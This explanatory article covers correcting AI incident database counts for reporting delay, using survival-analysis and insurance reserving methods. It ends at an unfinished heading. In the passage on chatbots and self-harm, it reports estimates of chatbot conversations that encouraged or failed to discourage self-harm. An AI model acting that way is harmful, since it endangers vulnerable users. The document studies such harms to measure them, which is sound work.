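# Correcting AI Incident Counts for Reporting Delay

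## How AI incidents enter databases and why recent counts are too low

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone, such as a self-driving car crash, a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition match or a scam with a cloned voice. Most draw on news reports. Researchers, journalists and governments count the entries to judge whether harm from AI is growing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford University's annual AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

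The number of database entries, plotted by the month the harm occurred, tends to fall in the most recent months because those incidents have had less time to reach the database. This can happen even while incidents are becoming more frequent. The time between an event and its first appearance in the database is called the reporting delay. Insurers have long corrected for such delays in counts of claims, and epidemiologists in counts of disease cases, but most users of AI incident counts have not. MIT publishes an interactive chart of incidents by year with a sensible warning that voluntary reporting causes sampling bias. Reporting delay is a separate problem, and it affects the chart's most recent year the most.

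### How the two databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on reports that anyone can submit through a public web form. An editor decides whether each report describes an incident, meaning any alleged harm or near miss to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Editors file all reports about the same event under one numbered incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a copy of the database from 10 March 2025, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent one. The most active submitters were current or former AIID editors.

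Submissions are still concentrated among a few contributors. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by about mid-2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. They also learned from the database's correspondence with contributors that most submit incidents they happen to recognise in articles they read, though some also use keyword alerts and searches. The date an incident enters AIID therefore depends a good deal on when one of a fairly small group of people comes across it.

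The incident numbers on the home page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached 1697 by 21 September 2026. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives an exact count of 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026, based on an export of MIT's tracker, which classifies AIID's incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) notes that AIID also publishes snapshots, which are dated copies of the whole database. Analysts can study reporting delay by comparing two snapshots to see which old incidents were added between them.

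The other large collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is almost fully automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. Language models sort the AI-related clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. A small model discards what looks irrelevant and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify the articles one by one, and each cluster gets the most common label among its articles.

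This software runs daily on clusters that are one to four days old. After the fourth day it stops adding articles to an event, and the OECD expects later articles to become separate events. A further step compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing entries and can merge them, but it misses many duplicates. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained.

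AIM is by far the larger of the two. The OECD's *AIM* page showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026, up from about 18,935 on 12 November, or about 30 new entries a day. This size is a poor guide to coverage, because in mid-2026 more than a third of the entries were hazards, in which nobody had yet come to harm. The OECD also switched to language models in November 2024 and began relabelling older entries with the new method, so a jump in the series around that date may have nothing to do with real events.

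### One incident, three dates

On 1 October 2024 a student attacked three five-year-old boys with a knife in Zürich-Oerlikon. Shortly before he went on trial for attempted murder, a Swiss news site, citing the indictment, reported that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The AI Incident Database added the case as Incident 1691 on 16 September 2026.

The incident date is 1 October 2024, the day of the attack. The publication date is the day the article about the indictment appeared. The entry date is 16 September 2026, which makes the reporting delay 715 days. At least part of that delay came before anyone could have submitted this article. The attack on three children would have been noticed at the time, but ChatGPT's part in it became public in the indictment.

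A case from Kechi, Kansas, had a different kind of delay. A local television station reported on 31 October 2022 that police had arrested a lieutenant for using a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. The case entered AIID on the same day as the Zürich attack, 1,416 days after that report.

A chart by incident date puts the Zürich attack in October 2024 and the Kechi case in 2022 or earlier, while a chart by entry date puts both in September 2026. A chart by entry date never needs revising, since a month's entries are complete when the month ends, but it measures how many incidents the database processed in that month. Daniel Atherton of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs AIID, publishes such counts every three months. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 incidents for August to October 2025, numbered 1153 to 1253. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident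 Roundup*, gave 108 for the following three months, and Atherton's August 2026 post gave 148 for May to July. This rise of nearly half in nine months could reflect more harm, more eager submitters, or a push to clear old cases like the one from Kechi.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has included old cases from the start. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant drew keywords from an existing set of links, searched Google for them, and read the relevant-looking results on the first three pages. Those first records are look-back entries, which are incidents that someone added by searching the past, often in a batch. Their delays depend on when someone decided to search and have little to do with how fast news of an incident normally travels.

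AIM lists each entry under the date of the news, so its chart shows press coverage over time. For example, a June 2026 breach of an Australian health department website is listed under 10 November, the date of the news that the prime minister had announced an AI regulator in response. Because the software finishes processing a cluster of articles in four days, the chart's most recent counts fall only slightly. The OECD also treats the chart as a record of coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 OECD paper, analyses how each theme's share of coverage rises and falls. Researchers who want to know when the harm happened have to find the incident dates separately, and the drop in recent counts reappears when they use those dates.

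*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged AIID, AIM and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, into 9,001 incidents. Where both dates were available, the date under which a database lists the incident came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the cases ran from 5 to 485 days. This isn't quite the reporting delay, because a listing date can be a date of publication, as it is in AIM. Some of the gaps are also overstated, because when a record gave only the month or year in which the harm began, the paper used the first day of that period. Even so, a median of nearly four months is long when counting the last quarter's incidents. The paper describes its own last quarter as incomplete because its records stop on 6 September 2026, but by its lag figures, the quarter before it must be well short too.

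Some incidents have no clear first date. Paeth and colleagues, writing as editors of AIID, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components came into use or when the harm to the families ended. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to date because they run for months and change over that time. For such incidents, the measured delay depends on which starting day the editor chooses.

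### Late incidents and incidents that never arrive

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone is in a position to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
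6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Every filter can delay an incident, and nearly every one can exclude it permanently. The delay in the Kechi case occurred at capture, while at least some of the delay in the Zürich case occurred earlier, at attribution or disclosure. The losses multiply. If each filter let through 80% of the incidents that reached it (an invented figure), about 26% would pass them all. Real filters are far more selective about some harms than others. A chatbot in the United States that produces a shocking answer and goes viral will almost certainly be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim has the means to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without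 anyone having identified the pattern.

That second case is a never-reported incident, which no database will ever record. Companies know of many other such incidents and have reason not to disclose them. Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that if a company keeps a written record of harm, a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to make the company hand it over. He also thinks governments, which collect such data for aviation and medicines, find it politically hard to gather facts that raise the liabilities of powerful firms. Existing legal duties to report are narrow, and most of the reports go to authorities without becoming public. Among 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the companies had themselves reported fewer than 2%.

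A database snapshot is missing both incidents that will be reported late and incidents that will never be reported. Analysts can estimate the delay by measuring how long past late incidents took to appear. Never-reported incidents provide no such data, so a correction for delay estimates only how many incidents the database will *eventually* hold. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls the yearly counts severe underestimates and blames commercial disincentives and high legal thresholds for reporting. Its argument is almost entirely about never-reported incidents, which no delay correction will recover.

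Reporting delay probably affects the total count less than incidents that databases never record, but it can affect the trend more. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias cancels out when one compares two periods. If databases miss nine incidents in ten in both years, the growth rate is still correct. Delay doesn't cancel out, because in any one snapshot databases have had more time to add incidents from the older period, which biases every recent trend downwards.

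### What remains mixed in a raw count

Even after every late report has come in, the count still combines three quantities that Mengesha and colleagues insist on separating: how often a given amount of use leads to harm, how much people use AI systems, and how readily people notice and report the harm.

In one detailed example, they estimated how many conversations American users had with a chatbot while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, they arrived at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a drop from 60% to a third. Over the same two years, the number of individual cases they found in AIID rose from two to six.

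On these estimates, each conversation became safer while total harm grew. A reader with only the database would see a threefold rise and might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply one company's figures to the whole market, and a change from two cases to six is too small to be reliable. But the three quantities can move in different directions, and a delay correction won't distinguish between them.

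### The reported fraction

The correction itself rests on one curve. Write $D$ for the reporting delay of an incident, the time from incident date to entry date. The reported fraction, $F(d)$, is the share of eventually recorded incidents that enter the database within a delay of $d$:

$$F(d) = P(D \le d)$$

Among incidents that are eventually reported, the share reported so far starts low and rises to 1 over time. It reaches 1 no matter how many incidents are never reported, because the share excludes them.

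In a hypothetical database, the number of incidents that will eventually be recorded rises by ten every month, and $F(d)$ is the same for every month. Someone downloads a snapshot on 30 June.

| Month of incident | Eventually recorded | Months elapsed, $d$ | $F(d)$ | In the database on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 90 |
| February | 110 | 4 | 0.8 | 88 |
| March | 120 | 3 | 0.7 | 84 |
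| April | 130 | 2 | 0.6 | 78 |
| May | 140 | 1 | 0.4 | 56 |
| June | 150 | 0 | 0.2 | 30 |

The second column rises by half, while the last column, which is all that someone with the snapshot can see, falls by two thirds. Someone who knew that $F(0)$ was 0.2 could recover the 150 by dividing June's 30 by 0.2.

The lags that Allmendinger and colleagues measured give three points on a real curve, with the listing date standing in for the entry date: about 0.25 at 5 days, 0.5 at 117 days and 0.75 at 485 days. This curve rises more slowly than the invented one, and with a curve like it, a month that ended a year ago would still be missing more than a quarter of its incidents.

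With $F(d)$ in hand, one can write down what a recent month's raw count contains:

$$\text{recorded so far} = \text{use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share ever recorded} \times F(d)$$

A delay correction removes the last factor and leaves the product of the other three. It also requires an estimate of $F(d)$. Tabulating how long each incident already in the database took to arrive overestimates $F(d)$, because slow reports of recent incidents aren't in the database yet. Statisticians call this distortion right truncation. The three points above have the same flaw, so the true curve probably climbs even more slowly than they suggest.

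## Which insurance methods fit AI incident data

Insurers' methods are an obvious source for an estimate of $F(d)$, but insurers face two different delay problems. In the first, a claim is on file and the insurer is waiting for it to develop further. In the second, an accident has happened but nobody has told the insurer yet. The incidents missing from a recent AI count present the second problem, because they are not on file anywhere. Recent research on how long car claims take to trigger a particular coverage addresses the first problem, so it is a poor fit even though it deals with long delays and incomplete observation.

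### When the waiting cases are visible

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. The event is often a death, but it can also be an entry in a database. In an invented example, a regulator publishes a list of ten collisions involving self-driving cars, and a researcher follows each one from the day of the crash until an AI incident database records it. The database records two of them at one month and one at three months. The researcher stops looking on a fixed date, when the other seven still have no entry. Three of those crashes are two months old on that date, and four are four months old.

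Those seven collisions are right-censored. The researcher knows that they exist and how long each had gone unrecorded in the database when observation ended.

The researcher saw three of the ten collisions enter the database within three months, which gives an estimate of 30%. That is probably too low, because the researcher followed three of the other collisions for only two months, and the database may have recorded some of them in the third. Leaving those three out gives three out of seven, or 43%, which is too high because it ignores the two months they went without an entry.

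The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which dates from 1958, uses each collision for as long as the researcher followed it. For each month with a new entry, the researcher calculates the share of not-yet-recorded collisions that stayed unrecorded through that month, then multiplies the shares together.

| Months since crash | Still waiting and under observation | Recorded | Share left unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
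| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The chance of going three months without an entry is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the estimated share recorded by month 3 is 36%. In general, if $d_j$ cases have their event at time $t_j$ and $n_j$ cases were still waiting and under observation just before it, the estimated probability of waiting longer than $t$ is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

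The 36% can also be calculated by giving each collision a weight of 0.1. When three collisions leave at month 2, their combined weight of 0.3 is split equally among the five that remain, raising each one's weight to 0.16. The collision recorded at month 3 therefore adds 16 percentage points to the 20 from month 1.

Kaplan–Meier can be much more accurate than discarding censored cases. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 cases under settings that censor about 31% of them. The true median time to the event was 25. Kaplan–Meier gave 25.09, while discarding the censored cases gave 22.06. The true upper quartile was 35.37, and the two estimates were 35.95 and 30.42, respectively.

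All of this relies on independent censoring, the assumption that when observation of a case ends is unrelated to how long its delay would have been. In the example, this means the three collisions that left at month 2 had the same chance of being recorded in the third month as the five that stayed. Without the assumption, the share recorded by month 3 could be anywhere from 30%, if the database recorded none of those three in the third month, to 60%, if it recorded all of them. The assumption is fairly safe when observation ends for every case on the same calendar date, as it does here. It would still fail if the database had become faster or slower over the period, because the recent crashes, which are cut off early, would then have different delays from the older ones.

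### How long a car claim takes to trigger a coverage

*A non-parametric estimator for Archimedean copulas under flexible censoring scenarios* (Michaelides, Pigeon and Cossette, 2024) applied these ideas to more than 600,000 Canadian car insurance claims from accidents between January 2015 and June 2021. Each policy had four coverages, and a claim could fall under several of them. The study concentrated on Accident Benefits, which pays for the insured person's own losses, such as missed income, and Bodily Injury, which pays for a third party's missed income or medical care. *Individual claims reserving using activation patterns* (Michaelides, Pigeon and Cossette, 2022), an earlier study of the same portfolio, found that these two coverages accounted for 85% of the money the insurer had to hold for open claims.

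An insurer often learns what a claim involves only gradually. A driver might report a dented car, and the insurer might learn some weeks later that someone in the other car has a neck injury. The study defines a coverage's activation delay as the time from the claim's report until the insurer records that the claim falls under that coverage. Most activations are quick. About 86% of the claims that triggered Bodily Injury coverage did so in the same calendar half-year as the report, and 1.69% took two years or more.

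The insurer can't always observe the delay in full. A claim may settle before it triggers the coverage, and the authors also stop the clock at 730 days. If $T$ is the activation delay and $X$ the time from report to settlement, the observed time is

$$Y = \min(T,\ X,\ 730\ \text{days})$$

The paper illustrates this with a shorter limit of 30 days. A claim triggers one coverage three days after the report and settles after 32 days without triggering the other. The observed time is 3 days for the first coverage, which is a complete delay, and 30 days for the second, which is a censored one.

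The aim was to find out whether claims that are slow to trigger one coverage are also slow to trigger the other. For this the authors used a copula, a function that describes how two quantities move together, separately from how each behaves on its own. They estimated it in three steps:

1. They estimated the distribution of one delay among claims whose other delay is close to a given value. This conditional estimator is a weighted Kaplan–Meier. Claims close to the given value count heavily, distant ones count little, and those whose other delay is censored don't count.
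2. They averaged these conditional estimates over all values of the other delay, using an ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate for how common each value is. They then did the same with the two coverages swapped and took a weighted average of the results. This gives the joint distribution of the two delays.
3. From the joint distribution they derived a curve that characterises the copula, and compared it with the curves of four standard copulas.

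In symbols, with $\hat F_{1|2}$ and $\hat F_{2|1}$ for the conditional estimates, $\tilde F_1$ and $\tilde F_2$ for the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimates and $w$ for the weight, the joint estimator is

$$\hat F(y_1,y_2) = w\int_0^{y_2}\hat F_{1|2}(y_1\mid z)\,d\tilde F_2(z) + (1-w)\int_0^{y_1}\hat F_{2|1}(y_2\mid z)\,d\tilde F_1(z)$$

The Joe copula, in which dependence is strongest at one end of the range, fit best. A goodness-of-fit test rejected it in about 5% of 1,000 simulations and rejected each of the other three copulas in at least 87%. Kendall's tau, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.27. This roughly means that in about 64% of random pairs of claims, the claim with the longer delay on one coverage also has the longer delay on the other.

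The authors then simulated delays from the fitted model, with 1 January 2019 as the valuation date. The simulated mean delay was 134.79 days for Accident Benefits, compared with an observed 131.52, and 257.26 days for Bodily Injury, compared with an observed 271.08. They attributed the larger error for Bodily Injury to the greater variability of those delays.

The errors of 2.5% and 5% are small, but it isn't clear which values were averaged to get the observed means. The paper's breakdown into half-years implies that the average Bodily Injury delay would be only about 250 days even if every claim had taken the longest time its bracket allows. The observed mean of 271 days must therefore come from a slower subset of claims or, more likely, include claims that never triggered the coverage, with the settlement time or the limit used as the delay. In the second case, the comparison tests whether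 the model reproduces the censored data, which is easier than recovering the underlying delays.

The good match also did not carry over to a closely related model. Michaelides, Pigeon and Cossette (2024) modeled the same claims without the 730-day limit in *Parametric estimation of conditional Archimedean copula generators for censored data*. A single Joe copula for all policyholders overshot the observed mean by 27 days for Accident Benefits and by 65 days for Bodily Injury. The errors fell to 6 and 7 days when they split policyholders into three age groups and simulated directly from the estimated dependence, without forcing it into a standard form. The association was much stronger for people born between 1970 and 1989 (a tau of 0.34) than for younger or older ones (0.19 and 0.18). If one insurer's car claims vary this much, a single delay model is unlikely to do well on a database that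 mixes car crashes with voice-cloning scams.

### What the copula does not link

Michaelides and colleagues use a copula to link the delay of one coverage to the delay of the other. They assume that the delays are independent of the censoring times, so their method doesn't handle data in which slow cases are also the ones that get censored.

Independence between delay and censoring is a strong assumption for insurance claims. Insurers normally close a file when they expect nothing more to come of it, so an early settlement is a sign that nobody was badly hurt. A serious accident keeps the file open longer and can also trigger more coverages. The data can't show how much this matters, because each claim shows only whichever came first, the activation or the end of observation. Some statistical models let delay and censoring depend on each other, but they need extra assumptions about the form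 of the dependence.

Copulas can also link the time between successive accidents to the reporting delay. *Copula-based Modeling for IBNR Claim Loss Reserving* (Zaroudi, Faridrohani and colleagues, 2022) did this for 140,228 policies of an Iranian car insurer, to predict how many claims were still to be reported. This is closer to what an AI incident count needs, since a burst of incidents could well slow down a small group of editors. But the likelihood, as written in the paper, multiplies the probability densities of the claims in the data without adjusting for the exclusion of claims reported after the cut-off date, so the model will tend to underestimate delays.

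### When settlement means never

Right censoring assumes that the awaited event can still happen after observation ends, but for many of the Canadian claims it can't. Of the claims that triggered at least one of the two coverages, 21.63% triggered both, 54.91% only Accident Benefits and 23.46% only Bodily Injury. Michaelides and colleagues treat each untriggered coverage as censored at settlement because not every claim affects every coverage, but that is a reason not to call it censoring. If a driver skids into a tree and nobody else is involved, there will never be a third party to compensate. In the example with the 30-day limit, Michaelides and colleagues themselves give the untriggered coverage an infinite delay.

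Settlement without activation is better described as a competing outcome, one that rules out the awaited event. Kaplan–Meier goes wrong here, sometimes seriously, because it shifts the weight of settled cases to those still waiting, as if both had the same prospects. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem cell transplant patients in which the estimated five-year risk of relapse was 0.515 when the analysis treated deaths as censoring and 0.316 when it treated them as a competing outcome.

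The ten collisions show the mechanism. Suppose the three that left at month 2 did so because the database's editors had examined and rejected them. They are no longer waiting for an entry, and their weight should stay with them. The correct calculation adds up the chance of an entry at each time:

$$\hat I(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat P(\text{still waiting just before } t_j)\times\frac{d_j}{n_j}$$

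At month 1, the first term is 1 × 2/10 = 0.2. Just before month 3, five of the original ten are still waiting, so the second term is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. The total is 30%, which equals the raw share, and Kaplan–Meier's 36% is too high. Statisticians call $\hat I(t)$ the cumulative incidence function.

The earlier study of these claims, by Michaelides and colleagues, avoided the problem by modelling which combination of the four coverages a claim had triggered by each half-year, with "not triggered" as one of the possible results. They assumed that a claim would trigger no new coverages after the fourth half-year. Their model is therefore the better template for a question about whether something will happen as well as when.

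### Incidents without a row

Fixing both problems would still not give a method for correcting incident counts, because the insurer's sample contains only claims that policyholders have already reported. The insurer can include a claim that has yet to trigger Bodily Injury in $n_j$, the number still waiting, since that claim already has a file and a report date. Nobody can include an AI incident in $n_j$ before it reaches the database.

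Without the regulator's list, the only data on the ten collisions would be three database entries, two with a delay of one month and one with a delay of three. From these entries, the database would appear to record two thirds of collisions within a month, but the true figure for the listed collisions is 20%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator does not correct this error. Every incident in the database has already been recorded, so no delays are censored and the estimator returns the raw proportions.

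This is right truncation: a case is in the data only if its event came before observation ended, and otherwise nothing shows that it exists. Hiabu, Hofman and Pittarello (2023), in *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies*, write the condition for insurance claims. In terms of AI incidents, an incident with date $u$ and reporting delay $D$ appears in a snapshot of date $c$ only if

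$$D \le c - u$$

The limit is tighter for recent incidents, which makes delays falsely appear to be shrinking. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a dataset of people who had died by 5 April 2020, those who fell ill on 20 March had all died within about 16 days, and those who fell ill on 31 March within about five. The second group would show a shorter average time to death even if the disease had not changed. An analyst who plots average reporting delay by month of incident will see the same pattern and might wrongly conclude that the editors have become faster.

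Databases of suspected drug reactions closely resemble AI incident databases, because both rely on voluntary reports and contain nothing about cases that have yet to occur. In *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) studied the delay between starting treatment and the onset of lymphoma in 64 French patients who developed the disease after taking a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. Allowing for truncation changed the estimated mean delay by 58 weeks or more, depending on the model.

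They also ran simulations in which the true delay was known. In one, the mean delay was 20 time units, and half of all delays were too long to appear in the data. The method that ignored truncation produced estimates equivalent to a mean of about 4. Increasing the sample from 100 cases to 500 barely changed this error, but it nearly eliminated the error of the method that allowed for truncation. Adding more entries of the same kind to an AI incident database therefore won't fix the problem by itself.

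Truncation also removes information that censoring keeps. With the regulator's list, the researcher can see that seven of the ten collisions still have no entry. With only the three database rows, the researcher can't tell how many collisions are missing. Seaman and colleagues note that when some delays are longer than the whole observation period, truncated data can give the shape of the delay distribution within that period but not the share of cases beyond it. Under ordinary censoring, the distribution is still fully known up to the end of observation.

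### Claims incurred but not reported

Insurers call the cases without a row claims incurred but not reported, or IBNR. The insurer is already liable for these claims, but nobody has reported them when it works out how much money to set aside. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) explains that insurers keep them separate from claims that are reported but not settled. Activation delays apply to reported claims. Michaelides and colleagues made this point about their earlier model, which has no process for predicting the number of unreported claims and needs another model to supply that number.

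According to Hiabu and colleagues, the money set aside for unreported claims is the insurer's most important provision in many lines of business. *Statistical Learning of Trade Credit Insurance Network Data* (2025) warns that a delay estimate that ignores truncation may leave the insurer with too little capital in trade credit insurance, which covers businesses against customers who don't pay.

An insurer could in principle treat the problem as one of censoring, because it knows every policy it has sold and could follow those without a claim as still waiting for one. *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (2019) notes that the usual claims data omit this information and follow only claims with at least one payment, so they are truncated. Doing the same for AI incidents would require a register of every AI system in use and everyone it affects, and no such register exists.

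Like any delay correction, the IBNR methods leave out cases that are never reported. Such cases matter less to insurers than to people counting AI incidents, because a policyholder has to report a claim to be paid.

### Which method to use

A censoring method fits when cases that are still waiting appear anywhere in the data, and a truncation method fits when they don't.

An outside list of events lets a researcher see which incidents are still waiting to be entered in the AI Incident Database (AIID). For example, California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and a researcher can follow each report until a matching entry appears in AIID. The waiting time runs from the incident date to the entry date or the snapshot date, whichever comes first. The list has to be independent of AIID, because a list compiled by looking up documents for incidents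 already in the database would also be truncated. It also makes sense to leave out collisions from the last few weeks before the snapshot, because companies may not have reported them yet.

Many reported collisions are too minor to make the news, and the database may never record them. The Kaplan–Meier curve will then level off below 100%, at the share of listed collisions that the database eventually records. The reported fraction $F(d)$ excludes never-reported incidents, so it equals the curve divided by that level. If the curve in the example levelled off at 60%, the reported fraction at three months would be 0.36/0.6, or 0.6. This requires following the collisions until the curve flattens. The result applies only to collisions, because a crash that a company must report by law and a scam that a victim is embarrassed about will have different delays.

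Censoring methods also fit when an incident is already in the database and is waiting for a later step, such as a classification by MIT's tracker, a second news report or a court ruling. This is the true parallel to the Canadian studies. An analyst could use the joint estimator almost unchanged to test whether incidents that are slow to get a second report are also slow to get a classification. Any outcome that makes the later step impossible, such as an editor merging the incident into another one, should count as a competing outcome. Rejection should also count as one if the analyst has access to the queue of submissions and is measuring how long editors take to accept them.

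Only truncation methods can estimate how many of last quarter's incidents the database will eventually hold, because incidents that haven't been entered yet don't appear in the data. These methods need only two dates for each recorded incident, the incident date and the entry date. They compare each delay only with incidents that happened long enough ago for a delay of that length to have been observed.

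## Estimating how long reports take

A truncation method needs the date each incident happened and the date it entered the database. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a field for the incident date, but the entry date is harder to get. The easiest substitute is the date of the first news article, but that gives the delay between the incident and its first news coverage, not the delay before it entered the database.

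### Finding the entry date

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists the dates that AIID's editors fill in. Every report (an article or other source document) has a publication date and the date someone downloaded its text. Every incident has an incident date, but the guide lists no field for the date an editor created the incident's record. Editors can mention that date in an optional free-text note if a long gap needs explaining.

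The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a chart called "Reporting Lag" which, according to its *Apps and Summaries*, shows the gap between each incident date and the publication of the first report. The chart leaves out the wait between publication and entry into the database, which lasted 1,416 days for the police stalking case from Kechi, Kansas. An analyst who uses this lag to correct a recent count will correct it too little, because the count is also missing incidents that newspapers have covered but AIID has not yet added.

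Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, seem to have measured the same thing when they corrected AIID's counts of self-driving car and deepfake incidents. They subtracted the incident date from the report date. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, which is believable for press coverage but very fast for a database that relies on people sending in articles.

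Two other dates in AIID, the submission date and the download date, are closer to the entry date. AIID must store the submission date, since it has a calendar of submissions by day, and the download date should usually be about the same. Both tend to be a little earlier than the entry date because a submission has to wait for an editor. They can be years earlier when an editor attaches an old report to a new incident.

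Comparing snapshots avoids these problems. If an incident is missing from the 1 March snapshot but present in the 1 April one, it entered the database in March, which is precise enough for a monthly table. When snapshots are further apart, incident numbers can help narrow down the entry date, because AIID appears to assign them in order. The Zürich knife attack entered as number 1691 on 16 September 2026, so incidents numbered just below it probably entered no later than that date, and those just above it no earlier.

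Anyone can download the snapshots. The AI Incident Database's *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database (AIID)*, an older guide for people who work on the site's code, explains how to restore one. The guide also describes a public read-only query interface. If that is still available, a researcher could use it to save a copy every week and get much closer to the true entry dates. Atherton and McGregor warn that a snapshot can lag behind the live site, so a researcher should use the date AIID made the backup, not the download date.

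The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is less convenient. Mengesha and colleagues found no bulk download and had to export its entries in batches of up to 100. To get entry dates, a researcher would have to start saving these exports regularly.

### Deciding what to count

Each incident should have one delay, however many articles cover it. The self-driving car data that Abraham and colleagues used had 565 reports on 75 incidents, an average of about 7.5 each. When a lawsuit or a regulator's notice concerns an incident already in AIID, editors attach it to that incident as a further report. A crash that entered the database within a week can therefore gain an article about the verdict three years later. Counting by article would record this as a three-year delay, and would also let the most heavily covered incidents dominate the estimate.

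One incident can also involve many harms. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms in 12 AIID entries from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. The estimate ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, with nearly all the harms coming from two entries that described broad patterns. A delay correction estimates only the number of records, even though one late record can describe thousands of victims.

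**Incident dates.** AIID's editors choose the incident date from a ranked list:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date harm first occurred, if it was ongoing
3. the earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the date of the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the source on which the editor based the record

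The last three are fallbacks for when nobody can establish the real date, and they usually make the delay look too short. Suppose a tenant-screening program wrongly rejects someone in January, a lawsuit follows in October, and AIID adds the case in November. If the lawsuit is the only dated event, the incident is dated to October instead of January, and the delay appears to be one month instead of ten.

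Leaving such cases out would bias the estimate toward shorter delays, because an incident that nobody can date probably took a long time to surface. It is better to mark these cases and run the estimate with and without them. Some are easy to find because editors are supposed to explain a lawsuit date in the notes.

An incident can still go in a monthly table when its source gives the month but not the day. If the source gives only the year, any choice of month is a guess, and a large number of incidents dated 1 January suggests such guesses. Older records may also follow different conventions, because the current guide applies by default to new work and to records that editors are actively revising.

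**Impossible and very long delays.** Abraham and colleagues dropped every record with a negative delay or a delay of more than five years, typically 8–13% of the total. Negative delays are a different problem from long ones because an incident can't enter a database before it happens. A negative delay is therefore an error, such as a mistyped year or a one-day difference between time zones. Someone can usually correct it by reading the source, which keeps the incident in the count.

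A six-year delay may be real. Analysts can reasonably leave such cases out if they describe the result as the number of incidents that will be recorded within five years.

**Merged and split records.** When editors find that two records describe the same incident, they retire one number and redirect it to the other. The merged incident should keep the earlier of the two entry dates. Splits are harder to date. AIID can have one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single fake video within it. If an editor adds the video's record a year after the campaign's, that year is a real delay in the count of records, even though the public already knew about the episode. An analyst can defensibly use either the video's own entry date or the campaign's, but should apply the same rule to every month.

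Editors can also remove a record, for instance when they learn that AI wasn't involved. The simplest rule is to take the list of incidents from the latest snapshot and use earlier snapshots only to find when each incident first appeared. Recent months will still contain some duplicates and mistakes that editors haven't found yet, which slightly offsets the undercount from late reports.

AIID's earliest entries were added retrospectively, and incidents from before the database existed could not have been entered quickly. Including those incidents would inflate the estimate of today's reporting delay, so an analyst should start with incidents that happened after the database was in regular operation.

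The analyst also has to choose a longest delay, $m$, and ignore incidents that take longer to be reported. A high limit includes more of the late incidents, but only old incidents can show how common very long delays are, and AIID may have worked differently then. The estimate is more stable with a low limit, but it covers only the incidents reported within that limit. Based on the lags Allmendinger and colleagues measured, a one-year limit would miss more than a quarter of incidents.

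Abraham and colleagues set the length of the period they correct to the 95th percentile of the lags in their data, which gave six months for self-driving cars and four for deepfakes. But truncation makes the lags in a snapshot too short, so the 95th percentile of those lags is too short as well.

### The reporting table

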